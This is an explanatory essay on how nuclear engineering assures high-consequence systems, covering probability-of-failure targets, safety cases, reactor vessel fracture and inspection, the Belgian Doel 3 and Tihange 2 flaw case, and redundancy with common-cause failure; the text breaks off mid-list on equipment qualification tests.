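# Assuring High-Consequence Software: What Carries Over from Nuclear Engineering

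## What must be shown before a system that must not fail is trusted?

High-consequence software is software whose failure could cause mass casualties or comparable irreversible harm. Examples include the programs that shut down nuclear reactors, the programs that move airliners' control surfaces, and the growing amount of code inside nuclear weapons. Before such a program goes into service, somebody must have assurance, which is justified confidence that the system has a stated property, together with the evidence and reasoning behind that confidence. Engineers first developed assurance methods for physical equipment, and the nuclear industry has some of the most explicit ones.

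The core of a pressurised water reactor sits in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, inside a steel vessel with walls about 20 centimetres thick. If a reading such as pressure or neutron flux leaves its permitted range, a protection system releases the control rods and stops the chain reaction. In many newer plants, a computer program triggers this shutdown.

Engineers know how steel fails. Cracks grow under repeated loads, neutrons make the metal more brittle, and fracture mechanics relates a crack's length and the stress on it to the point at which it spreads suddenly. So a designer can calculate the largest crack the vessel would survive and compare it with the smallest crack an inspector can find. This is theory-based design, in which a tested theory predicts how the item behaves and fails, and the designer can calculate the margin. The program doesn't crack or wear. If it fails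 to trip the reactor, someone made a mistake in the specification, the design or the code, and conditions in the plant have exposed it. No theory relates the size of such a mistake to the size of its effect, so one wrong character may be harmless for thirty years or may block the first shutdown.

Roughly speaking, the calculation, backed by tests and inspection, justifies relying on the vessel. To justify relying on the program, people have offered test results, records of careful development, mathematical proofs and the presence of a second, different shutdown system, and they still disagree about how much each should count.

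### The vocabulary of failure

The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nuclear glossary defines a hazard as "the potential for harm or other detriment". A fault is a defect in the system, such as a cracked pipe or a wrong comparison in a line of code. (British nuclear documents also use "fault" for an upset in the plant, such as the loss of a coolant pump, but "initiating event" is clearer.) A failure is the loss of the ability to function within acceptance criteria. By the IAEA definition, it begins when the ability is lost, whether or not anyone needs the function at the time. A backup can therefore fail months before a test or an emergency reveals it.

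A system can contain many faults and seldom fail, so the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it will fail. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data on large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear only roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Random failures come from physical causes such as wear. Relays of one type burn out at a fairly steady rate, which an engineer who watches enough of them can measure in failures per hour or per year. Systematic failures come from faults in specification, design or code, and recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. The fault may not be in the code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, trace the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes that involved MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to safety requirements that did not deal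 with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

Littlewood thinks probability applies to software failures even though they are "systematic", in that a program that fails on one input will fail on it every time. Nobody knows when the plant will next produce an input that triggers the fault, so the time of the next failure is as uncertain as it is for a relay and calls for the same kind of measure. The IAEA glossary, however, calls software reliability "usually a qualitative measure", because there is no generally recognised way to quantify it. The two positions are compatible, since a program in a given plant can have a definite probability of failing even if nobody can find out what it is.

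A reactor protection system spends nearly all its life waiting. Britain's regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, illustrates the idea with the net under a tightrope walker: take the net away and the act goes on as before. The useful measure for such a system is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when the plant calls on it. The accident frequency follows by multiplication:

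accident frequency = demand frequency × pfd

If an upset calls for a shutdown once in ten years and the protection has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the protection will fail to stop an upset at a rate of 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ a year. Both factors need scrutiny. ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which an operator divides one source of demands into many small ones until each looks negligible. A pfd also leaves out cases where a safety system acts when it shouldn't, which can create a hazard of its own.

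Somebody must also decide which worst-case events the designers must show the plant can withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. These events make up the design basis. An event's frequency helps determine whether it is included. Under the ONR guide, an upset inside the plant may belong to the design basis if its frequency exceeds 10⁻⁵ per year, and an external event such as an earthquake may belong if its frequency exceeds 10⁻⁴ per year.

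Behind any one safeguard stand others. This is defence in depth, and the IAEA counts five levels of it:

1. prevent abnormal operation
2. detect and control deviations before they become accidents
3. protect the core with safety systems if they do
4. limit a severe accident that those systems fail to stop
5. reduce the harm to people from whatever radioactive material escapes

The reactor protection system belongs to the third level. The scheme depends on the levels being independent, so that one mistake cannot defeat several of them.

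The same worry arises inside a single safety system. Redundancy means having several items that can perform the same function, such as three identical pressure sensors where one would do. If a technician miscalibrates all three, the result is a common cause failure, in which several redundant items fail from one shared cause. Diversity is redundancy by different means, intended to keep one fault from defeating every channel. For example, a designer might trip the reactor on temperature as well as on pressure. The distinction matters a great deal for software because identical copies of a program contain identical faults.

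ONR ties these measures to the pfd that an operator wants to claim. One good channel is usually enough for a pfd of 10⁻² or worse. Between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, inspectors look for at least two redundant means of doing the job, and between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ those means should be diverse. For a pfd below 10⁻⁴, the operator should avoid relying on software alone. Below 10⁻⁶, the guide advises redesigning the plant, where possible, so that it doesn't need such a system.

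### How reliable, and how sure

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a judgment of how safe any critical system is and of how confident the assessors can be in that assessment. A claim that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻⁴ is therefore incomplete without a confidence level. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

Earthquake engineers distinguish a component's chance of failing from their confidence in that estimate, and they use one term that covers both. The IAEA glossary defines "high confidence of low probability of failure" as the level of shaking at which there is 95% confidence that a component has less than a 5% chance of failing. The 95% describes the engineers' knowledge, so more testing or better analysis could raise it without any change to the component.

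For very reliable systems the doubt can matter more than the reliability. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident that a pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴, and have no idea how bad it is if they are wrong. In the worst case the system then fails every time. The probability they should give to failure on the next demand could be as high as

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

which is about five hundred times the figure they started with. Assessors usually know enough to rule out anything so extreme, but they have to say what they know and why.

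A system's safety and our confidence in it can also change by different amounts. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a second, independently developed program probably makes a system a good deal safer. It increases confidence less, because nobody can say how much safer the system becomes.

Regulators don't always state failure probabilities on the same basis, even within one document. Most of the probabilities in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) are conservative, at 95 to 99% confidence, whereas the risk model of a whole plant typically uses best estimates. One system can therefore have two different failure probabilities without contradiction.

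### Typical targets and their units

The most famous target comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a target for each catastrophic failure condition of an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. "Catastrophic" means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Checking that total for every aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

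So 10⁻⁹ rests on rough estimates and a convenient round number, and it applies to less than people often suppose. The FAA applies it only to "statistically controllable" contributors, and separately requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. The agency accepts planned, systematic checking, which it calls development assurance, as protection against mistakes in the requirements, design and code of complex systems. The checking must be more rigorous where the possible effects are more severe. An airliner's certificate therefore doesn't show that anyone has measured its software's failure rate at 10⁻⁹.

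The customary target for a reactor pressure vessel is fewer than 10⁻⁷ gross failures per year. The plant has no second vessel to take over, so the evidence that the vessel meets this target has to come from the steel itself. ONR uses the same number as a threshold. A plant needs no special safety system against an event that would require protection less than once in ten million years, provided the operator has already reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For accidents that could kill a hundred people or more, the threshold is ten times lower.

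Targets for computer-based protection are less demanding. ONR treats a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ as the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system, because anything better is difficult to demonstrate. The requirement for the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, was 10⁻³, according to Littlewood.

American nuclear weapons must meet the Walske criteria. According to *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022), these limit the chance of accidental nuclear yield to one in a billion under routine conditions and one in a million in abnormal environments such as a fire. The first limit applies to a weapon's whole lifetime and the second to each exposure to an accident. The weapon must also work when the president orders its use. Epifanovskaya, a former systems engineer in the weapons complex,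 argues that software testing alone cannot show that a digital weapon meets the criteria.

The aviation and reactor protection figures cannot be compared directly, because one is a rate of failure per hour and the other is a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Comparing them requires knowing how often demands occur, which depends on the plant rather than the protection system. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that runs continuously at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour fails about 10⁻⁵ times a year. A protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ that faces one demand a year fails when needed about 10⁻⁴ times a year, or ten times as often, although the original figures differ by a factor of a hundred thousand. If the demand comes once in a thousand years, the protection system fails when needed about 10⁻⁷ times a year, roughly a hundred times less often than the continuously running system.

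The expected frequency of failures also depends on the size of the fleet. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 15 million flight hours a year, so one failure condition with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur about once in 67 years across the fleet. Four hundred reactor vessels, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ a year, would have about one failure in 25,000 years.

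Even within one industry, the choice of unit involves some judgement. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that aviation statistics may count accidents per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and prefers hours because time of exposure relates best to people's lives. But if most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, a rate per hour makes long flights look safer than short ones. The Walske figures are even harder to convert. To turn the second figure into a yearly risk, an analyst would need to know how often weapons end up in fires.

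### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, uses two scales to deal with the problem of units. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has one band for functions used no more than once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Rare demands: average pfd | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
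|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. ONR mentions the same conversion for its own three classes of safety system.

An engineer finds the required level by working backwards from the hazard. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once in five years and the company can tolerate one resulting explosion in ten thousand years. The shutdown function then needs a pfd of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3.

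For random hardware failures, the engineer can calculate from component failure rates whether the design reaches its band. Software has no such rates, so the standard instead recommends methods for specifying, coding and testing, with more demanding ones at higher levels. "SIL 3 software" therefore means that the developers worked in a certain way, not that its pfd has been measured. The claim that these methods lead to fewer than one failure in a thousand demands rests on expert judgement.

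### The origin of safety cases

Someone must argue that a particular plant meets these numbers and levels, and in Britain that duty grew out of an accident. In October 1957 the core of a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, and the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated the regime that Britain still uses. The operator needs a site licence, and to keep it must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe in its stated context. Inspectors then examine the argument. The offshore oil industry adopted the same approach after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and "assurance case" later became the general name for such arguments about properties other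 than safety. ONR now expects a nuclear safety case to centre on a fault schedule, which lists every postulated fault with unacceptable consequences, how often it is expected to occur, and the systems the operator relies on to stop it.

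## How is a reactor vessel justified when nothing backs it up?

Most equipment in a nuclear plant has a backup. A spare pump starts when the first one stops, and if a pipe breaks, emergency systems inject cooling water. But if the reactor vessel burst, the core could lose water faster than those systems could replace it, and fragments might break through the containment building. British engineers say that such a component has no "line of protection", so the operator has to argue that it will not burst at all, and the burden of proof is high. Under ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), a guide for inspectors, an operator should argue this way only if the consequences of failure are unacceptable or nobody can show that they are acceptable.

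ONR expects the vessel to be as free of defects as possible, and to tolerate any that remain. Engineers use fracture mechanics to calculate how large a defect the vessel can tolerate.

### Critical crack size

A crack concentrates stress at its tip. Engineers measure how severe the conditions there are with the stress intensity factor, K:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress pulling the crack open, a is the crack's depth, and Y is a number, often close to 1, that depends on the shape of the crack and the component. Each steel also has a fracture toughness, K_Ic, which laboratories measure by loading specimens that already contain a sharp crack. While K is below K_Ic the crack doesn't run. When K reaches K_Ic, it can run through brittle steel in a fraction of a second. Setting the two equal gives the critical depth:

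a_c = (1/π) × (K_Ic / Yσ)²

As an illustration, take Y = 1.12, the usual value for a long, shallow surface crack. Suppose the steel is warm and tough, with a toughness of 200 MPa√m, and the stress is 200 MPa:

a_c = (1/π) × (200 / (1.12 × 200))² ≈ 0.25 m = 250 mm

The vessel wall is only about 200 mm thick, and the formula with this Y holds only for cracks much shallower than the wall, so nobody should read 250 mm as a real prediction. But it does indicate that steel this tough can tolerate a very deep crack. Now suppose that neutrons and cold have reduced the toughness to 60 MPa√m, and that a thermal shock has raised the stress to 300 MPa:

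a_c = (1/π) × (60 / (1.12 × 300))² ≈ 0.010 m = 10 mm

The toughness has fallen by a factor of about three and the stress has risen by half. Because the formula squares both, the critical crack is 25 times smaller.

A thermal shock can follow a pipe break. The emergency systems inject cold water, which chills the inner surface of the vessel while the rest of the wall stays hot. The hot steel behind the surface keeps it from shrinking as it cools, which puts it in tension just as it becomes more brittle. If the pressure in the vessel then recovers, the load on a crack rises further. Engineers call this combination pressurised thermal shock.

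Bargmann's *How safe are nuclear pressure vessels in 2001?* gives critical crack depths for a modern vessel at the end of a 40-year life, with a nominal toughness of 190 MPa√m. The best estimates assume a crack shaped like half an ellipse, while the pessimistic ones assume a crack that extends a long way along the surface.

| Loading | Assumed frequency per year | Critical depth, best estimate | Critical depth, pessimistic |
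|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, upsets and tests | 1 | 127 mm | 76 mm |
| Small steam line break | 4 × 10⁻² | 51 mm | 25 mm |
| Large loss of coolant | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 mm | 6 mm |

The 6 mm figure applies if the wall has cooled so far that the steel has left its tough range.

### Embrittlement and surveillance specimens

Vessel steel is brittle when cold and tough when hot, and it changes from one to the other over some tens of degrees. A new vessel operates far above that range. But neutrons from the core knock atoms out of place, and over the years tiny clusters of copper and other elements form in the steel. The clusters make it harder for the steel to deform at the tip of a crack, so the steel must be hotter to be tough. Engineers track this change with a reference temperature for the transition, RT_NDT. American rules, which Belgian engineers also apply, limit this temperature to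 132 °C for the vessel's forged steel.

Formulas predict the rise in this temperature from the neutron dose and from the amounts of copper, nickel and phosphorus in the steel. The operator can check the prediction before the vessel depends on it. Engineers place capsules containing samples of the same steel and weld metal inside the vessel, nearer to the core than the wall is, so the samples age faster. Every few years they withdraw a capsule and break the samples to estimate the wall's condition years later. The Belgian operator Electrabel withdrew four capsules from each of two reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, and obtained results for a dose equivalent to at least 60 years of operation. For 40 years of operation, the measured rise was at least 10 °C smaller than the formula predicted.

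The specimens are useful only if they resemble the vessel. ONR warns inspectors that trace elements, heat treatment and the mix of neutron energies can affect the results, and that operators should avoid extrapolating far beyond their data.

### Qualified inspection

A critical crack depth of 10 mm is reassuring only if an inspection would find a smaller crack. Inspectors mainly use ultrasound for thick steel. A probe sends sound into the wall, a crack reflects some of it, and the echo shows the crack's position and approximate size.

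Early inspection results were poor. Bargmann describes trials in 1979 in which the best standard practice had about an even chance of detecting a crack one inch (25 mm) deep, his best estimate of the critical depth in a large loss-of-coolant accident. The chance of detection exceeded 95% only for cracks deeper than about two inches. In 1976, a British study group under Walter Marshall had calculated that vessels would fail less than once in ten million reactor-years. According to Bargmann, the group relied on ultrasonics experts who were too optimistic about what they could find.

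The industry now tests the inspection as well as the vessel. ONR favours the method of the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which grew out of work on Sizewell B. The operator first specifies the types, sizes and orientations of defect that the inspection must find. The inspection's designers then explain in physical terms why it should find those defects, and back this up with practical trials. Inspectors usually take blind trials. A body free from commercial pressure, preferably an independent one, judges both the procedure and the people who carry it out.

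ONR combines the inspection and the fracture calculation in a single ratio, the defect size margin:

defect size margin = critical crack size at end of life ÷ crack size that inspection reliably detects

The calculation accounts for crack growth and embrittlement over the vessel's life. For the most critical components, ONR looks for a margin of at least 2, a figure that originated in studies for the Sizewell B public inquiry. In the 10 mm example, the inspection would therefore have to detect 5 mm cracks reliably, and smaller ones if cracks could grow in service.

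Even carefully made vessels need inspection. In 1996 inspectors at Sizewell A, an older British station, found cracks up to 25 mm deep and 4.4 metres long in boiler shells 57 mm thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment when manufacturers built the boilers in the early 1960s, and had gone unnoticed for about thirty years.

### Leak before break

A leak, like an inspection, can warn operators of a crack. If the crack grows slowly through a wall and then stays stable, fluid leaks out and the operators can shut the plant down before anything bursts. Engineers call this leak before break. American engineers developed the argument so that they could stop designing plants for the violent effects of sudden pipe breaks. To use it, an operator has to show that a crack through the wall would remain stable, leak enough for the instruments to detect, and leave time to act.

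Experience with pipes gives it some support. In the incidents on record, most of them in stainless steel pipework, cracks went through the wall, leaked, and stayed stable until someone noticed. But ONR points out that those pipes were under normal loads at the time, so the incidents don't show how a cracked pipe would behave in an accident.

ONR accepts leak before break only as a supporting argument for components of the highest reliability, and suggests that inspectors may give it little weight for thick walls. In the worked example, the embrittled vessel's critical crack is 10 mm deep in a 200 mm wall, so a crack could spread rapidly when it was only a twentieth of the way through, before any water leaked.

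### Incredibility of failure

Operating experience can't directly show how often a vessel with all these precautions would fail. According to ONR, the world's water-cooled reactors had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2015, which is far too few to confirm a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁷ a year.

Britain's Technical Advisory Group on the Structural Integrity of Nuclear Plant (TAGSI) considered how to justify a vessel that has no backup, and *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) sets out its conclusions. Conventional pressure vessels have a demonstrated failure frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. To call failure "incredible", the operator must justify a frequency below 10⁻⁷ a year, less than a hundredth of that.

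TAGSI's answer was to build the safety case from several "legs", each a conceptually different kind of argument. British safety cases commonly have four legs: design and manufacture, functional tests such as overpressure tests, failure analysis, and forewarning of failure, which includes inspection and leak detection. TAGSI called this conceptual defence in depth because the layers are arguments rather than equipment.

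The group also proposed that assessors estimate a probability of failure for each leg, using only the information in that leg, and then combine the estimates. They can express each leg's strength as its "worth", and a total worth above 7 corresponds to a failure frequency below 10⁻⁷ a year. So worth works like a logarithm, and a probability of 10⁻³ gives a worth of 3. Three legs with worths of 3, 2.5 and 2 have a total worth of 7.5, which corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

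Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the legs are independent. Two independent legs worth 3.5 each total 7. But if the cause that defeats the first leg also defeats the second one time in ten, the combined probability is 10⁻³·⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the true total is 4.5, which is worse than the record of conventional vessels.

Shared causes of this kind do occur. In 2014 the manufacturer of the Flamanville 3 vessel in France reported tests on a forging made in the same way as the vessel's head and bottom dome. The steel near the centre contained about 0.30% carbon, above the specified maximum of 0.22%. It absorbed an average of 52 joules in impact tests, below the 80 joules the code required. Such a defect would weaken both the manufacturing leg and the failure analysis, which assumes that the steel meets its specification. The French regulator accepted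 the bottom dome subject to further inspection but required the operator to replace the head.

Even when the legs are independent, it makes little sense to multiply their failure rates if both are estimates of the same thing. If operating experience and a fracture calculation each suggest a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ a year, their agreement should make us more confident of 10⁻⁴, but it doesn't establish 10⁻⁸. Multiplication makes sense for the probabilities of events that must all happen before the vessel fails, such as a large crack being present, the inspection missing it and a severe thermal shock occurring.

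ONR tells inspectors to assess each leg separately, look for anything that could undermine more than one, and only then judge the whole case. TAGSI's framework is still under development. *Future challenges for structural integrity of high-integrity components*, a collection edited by Flewitt, Sharples and colleagues (2025), includes a paper on multi-legged cases and another on protection against manufacturing defects.

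### Doel 3 and Tihange 2

Many of these arguments were tested at two Belgian reactors. In 2012 a routine ten-yearly inspection of Doel 3 revealed thousands of flaws in the vessel's steel. Inspectors then found similar flaws at Tihange 2, whose vessel had been made by the same process. Both reactors had been running for about thirty years.

The flaws were hydrogen flakes. Hot steel can dissolve more hydrogen than cold steel, so as a large forging cools, hydrogen comes out of solution and collects around impurities. The gas pressure and local embrittlement then open small cracks. According to ONR's account, the original inspections could have detected the flakes, which should have been reported, and nobody has explained why they weren't.

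The flakes lay in a favourable direction, almost parallel to the surface of the vessel. The main stress in a pressurised cylinder acts around its circumference, so it pulls along the flakes and does little to open them. Their number was the difficulty, because the American engineering code that Electrabel used had no procedure for thousands of closely spaced flaws of this kind.

Electrabel's engineers adapted the code. They used the ultrasonic measurements to draw a box around each flaw, then modelled the flaw as a larger circular crack. They merged two flaws if one was close enough to raise the other's stress intensity by more than 6%, which affected 17.6% of the flaws at Tihange 2. They then calculated an acceptable size for each crack from its depth, its angle and the local embrittlement of the steel.

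Electrabel found that every flaw at Tihange 2 was within its acceptable size, and that fatigue would enlarge the flaws by at most 2.18% over the vessel's life. At Doel 3, one margin was only 10% in the first calculation but over 50% in a more detailed three-dimensional analysis.

The engineers also had to allow for the steel around the flakes, which contained more impurities than the rest of the vessel. Measurements and formulas suggested that these impurities could raise RT_NDT by another 17 °C. Electrabel allowed for 50 °C, and the highest resulting RT_NDT at Tihange 2 was 106.9 °C, below the 132 °C limit.

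Electrabel then calculated a probability. The engineers listed sequences of events that could cause a thermal shock, estimated how often each would occur, and used a fracture mechanics program to find the chance that a flaw would start to grow in each one. The total is a sum:

frequency of crack initiation = Σ (frequency of sequence × chance that it starts a crack)

The calculated frequency of cracks starting was 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year for Tihange 2 and 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ for Doel 3. The American criterion allows cracks to go through the wall at a rate of up to 10⁻⁶ a year. Electrabel cautiously applied the same limit to cracks that merely start. It was less cautious in taking the thermal shock sequences from a study of an American plant, Beaver Valley 1, although it replaced their frequencies with estimates for Tihange 2.

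The Belgian regulator, FANC, did not treat the number as decisive. In January 2013 it still had questions about the inspection technique, the origin of the flaws, the properties of the steel and the strength of the vessels under severe loads (FANC, 2013). In May it allowed the reactors to restart but required further work.

In March 2014 Electrabel took both reactors out of service again, ahead of schedule, after irradiated samples of flaked steel turned out to be more brittle than the engineers had expected. A new inspection that year used a procedure qualified for the flakes. According to Tweer (2018), a critic of the reactors' continued operation, the regulator's technical subsidiary Bel V concluded that the flaws now had "a substantially increased structural significance" compared with the 2012 findings. The figure of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ was based on the 2012 flaw sizes, so one of its main inputs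 was out of date within two years, and no one could have foreseen that from the figure alone.

Electrabel wrote new safety cases, and FANC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States to review them. ORNL was well qualified, though not a complete outsider, since it had developed the fracture program used in the 2012 calculation. Meanwhile, critics had suggested that hydrogen might make the flakes grow during operation. FANC (2015) restates the regulator's earlier view that significant growth was unlikely, because the flaws still looked like ordinary hydrogen flakes after thirty years and fatigue was the only plausible way they could spread.

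FANC authorised a second restart in November 2015. It required inspections at the next refuelling and at least every three years after that to check directly whether the flakes were growing. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors found no new flakes in the first round. They recorded some additional flaws, the magazine reported, but attributed them to changes in inspection conditions. Doel 3 closed permanently in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, under Belgium's nuclear phase-out law.

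### How elusive is a low probability?

The Belgian figures belong to a long series of such calculations. In *On the elusiveness of low probabilities of nuclear pressure vessel failure* (2007), Östberg reviewed published estimates of failure probability for vessels in general and found values from 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a 6,000-fold range. Few of the studies gave any range of uncertainty, so a cautious reader could not choose a suitably pessimistic value or judge whether two results really disagreed.

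Östberg also looked for another field in which people had predicted such low probabilities and then compared them with what happened. He asked statisticians about fruit fly genetics, where populations are very large, and a computing expert about circuits with many components, but none of them could give him a usable case.

The hundredfold gap that TAGSI wanted to close had also been disputed before. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the median vessel failure rate at 10⁻⁷ a year. Two years later the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, objected that the study had divided the failure rate of non-nuclear vessels by 100 to allow for better design and inspection, and that nobody had confirmed the factor. TAGSI's legs give reasons to believe there is an improvement, but scoring a leg for worth still requires someone to judge how much it contributes.

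Bargmann's simple model makes it possible to see where the uncertainty comes from. He assumes that a major welded region contains about 50 cracks deeper than a quarter of an inch. For a large loss of coolant, with inspection at the 1979 standard, the chance that any one of them is over an inch deep and escapes detection is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by the frequency of the accident gives

50 × (6 × 10⁻⁶) × (4 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year

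which is close to the customary target. But the middle factor depends on how quickly cracks become rarer as they get larger. Bargmann took his central assumption from a set of 228 measured defects, the largest of which was only 0.45 inches deep. The calculation therefore extrapolates to cracks more than twice as deep as any in the data. With two other published assumptions about crack sizes, the answer becomes 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The fracture theory is the same in all three cases, and so is the accident.

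Operating for 10,000 reactor-years without a vessel failure doesn't prove that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ a year, though Östberg complains that people too often cite it as proof. If the rate were exactly 10⁻⁴, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in that time.

The uncertainty can change decisions. Östberg estimated the expected cost of a vessel failure over a reactor's remaining 35 years by multiplying a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, a 10% chance that the containment would break and damage of $6,800 billion. This gave about $1.4 billion, comparable to the estimated loss from closing a Swedish reactor early. With the lowest published failure rate, 10⁻⁸, the same calculation gives about $240,000. Östberg admits that his assumptions are "eclectic", since he combines a high failure rate from a study of boiling water reactors with a containment figure for pressurised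 water reactors. His broader point still holds, because the published failure rates differ enough that choosing between them could change the decision.

Because adequate reliability data are scarce, ONR's inspectors rely mainly on deterministic evidence rather than on these figures. The operator assumes a pessimistic crack, pessimistic material properties and a severe load, and shows that the vessel would survive with a margin. A probabilistic argument is unlikely to be enough without substantial evidence of this kind. ONR uses the failure rate mostly to limit what an operator can claim. It considers rates much lower than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per vessel-year implausible, and accepts that no safety case can formally prove rates this low.

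This guidance may soon change. ONR had scheduled a review of the guide for April 2026, but the September 2024 issue still appears to be the latest. ONR is also revising the broader principles that the guide interprets, including those on structural integrity (ONR, 2026), and expects to publish them in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

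A weakness of deterministic evidence is that somebody must choose the worst crack and the worst load. Before 2012, nobody had included thousands of hydrogen flakes in the analysis of the Belgian vessels. To guard against such surprises, ONR asks for enough separate measures that a shortfall in one cannot burst the vessel by itself, and it expects some inspections to look for damage that nobody has predicted. If an inspection finds an unexpected flaw, engineers can still measure it, put its size into the fracture equations and calculate how much margin remains, as Electrabel's engineers did for the flakes.

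## What do redundancy and stress testing add for physical equipment?

Where equipment has backups, the designer accepts that any one sensor, pump or diesel generator may fail, and the safety case relies on enough of them working in an accident. Whether enough of them work depends on how reliable each item is, but much more on whether a single cause could disable them all at once.

### Four channels and a vote

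A typical protection system, including the one at Sizewell B, has four channels and trips the reactor when any two of them call for it. Requiring two channels, rather than one or all four, prevents a single faulty sensor from shutting down the station unnecessarily or blocking a shutdown when one is needed.

With two-out-of-four voting, the system fails on demand only if at least three channels fail. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

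P(system fails) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The factor of 4 appears because any one of the four channels may be the one still working. For p = 10⁻², the probability of failure is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 2,500 times lower than for a single channel. When one channel is out of service for maintenance, two of the remaining three must work, and the probability of failure rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

As with the legs of a vessel's safety case, the multiplication is valid only if the channels are independent. In the 1970s the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from shared causes, and that a shared cause always disables every channel. The rest remain independent:

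P(system fails) ≈ 4[(1 − β)p]³ + βp

If 5% of failures are common cause, independent failures contribute 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the system's failure probability and common-cause failures contribute 0.05 × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Common-cause failures then account for 99% of the total, which is more than a hundred times the figure from the simple calculation.

| Share of failures that are common cause (β) | Probability that the four-channel system fails |
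|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻³ |

So redundancy can improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%. Adding a fifth or a fiftieth channel makes almost no difference. The designer has to make each channel better or find ways to reduce β, such as putting the channels in separate rooms, buying from different suppliers or having different technicians calibrate them. (If all four channels run the same program, β for a fault in that program is close to 1.)

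Analysts estimate β from records of past failures, or from checklists that lower the estimate for precautions like these. For hardware, the estimate is usually between 1% and 10%. The model is crude, since many shared causes disable two channels and leave the others working. A bigger problem is that common cause failures are rare, so analysts have few records to work from, and those records can't include a cause that hasn't occurred yet.

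ONR expects operators to justify the beta factors they choose. Its usual limit for systems without diversity is 10⁻⁴, even if the calculation gives a lower figure, and any claim below 10⁻³ needs a specific justification. Inspectors may consider 10⁻⁵ in exceptional cases. For the channels in the example, that would require β to be below 0.1%.

### Equipment qualification

A single accident can make redundant equipment fail together. If a large pipe breaks inside the containment building, steam surrounds every sensor and cable in the area at once, and they may all be thirty years old and come from the same factory.

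A 1998 IAEA report describes how such equipment can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Cable insulation may crack with age but still work in dry air, so routine tests don't detect the cracks. In hot steam, moisture enters the cracks and the cable short-circuits. If all the redundant cables have aged the same way, they may fail within minutes of each other.

Equipment qualification is the demonstration that equipment will still do its job under the worst conditions in the design basis, even at the end of its service life. ONR's *Equipment Qualification*, a guide for inspectors reissued in April 2026, presents it partly as a defence against common cause failure. The preferred method is a type test, in which a laboratory puts a sample of the equipment through a lifetime of wear and then through an accident. For a pressure sensor with its cable and connectors, a full sequence runs roughly as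 follows:

1. Measure the new specimen's accuracy, response time and electrical insulation.
2. Heat it in an oven for weeks or months to imitate decades of ageing, and operate it as many times as it would operate in service.
3. Expose it to gamma rays, usually from cobalt-60, until it has received its lifetime dose and often the accident dose as well.
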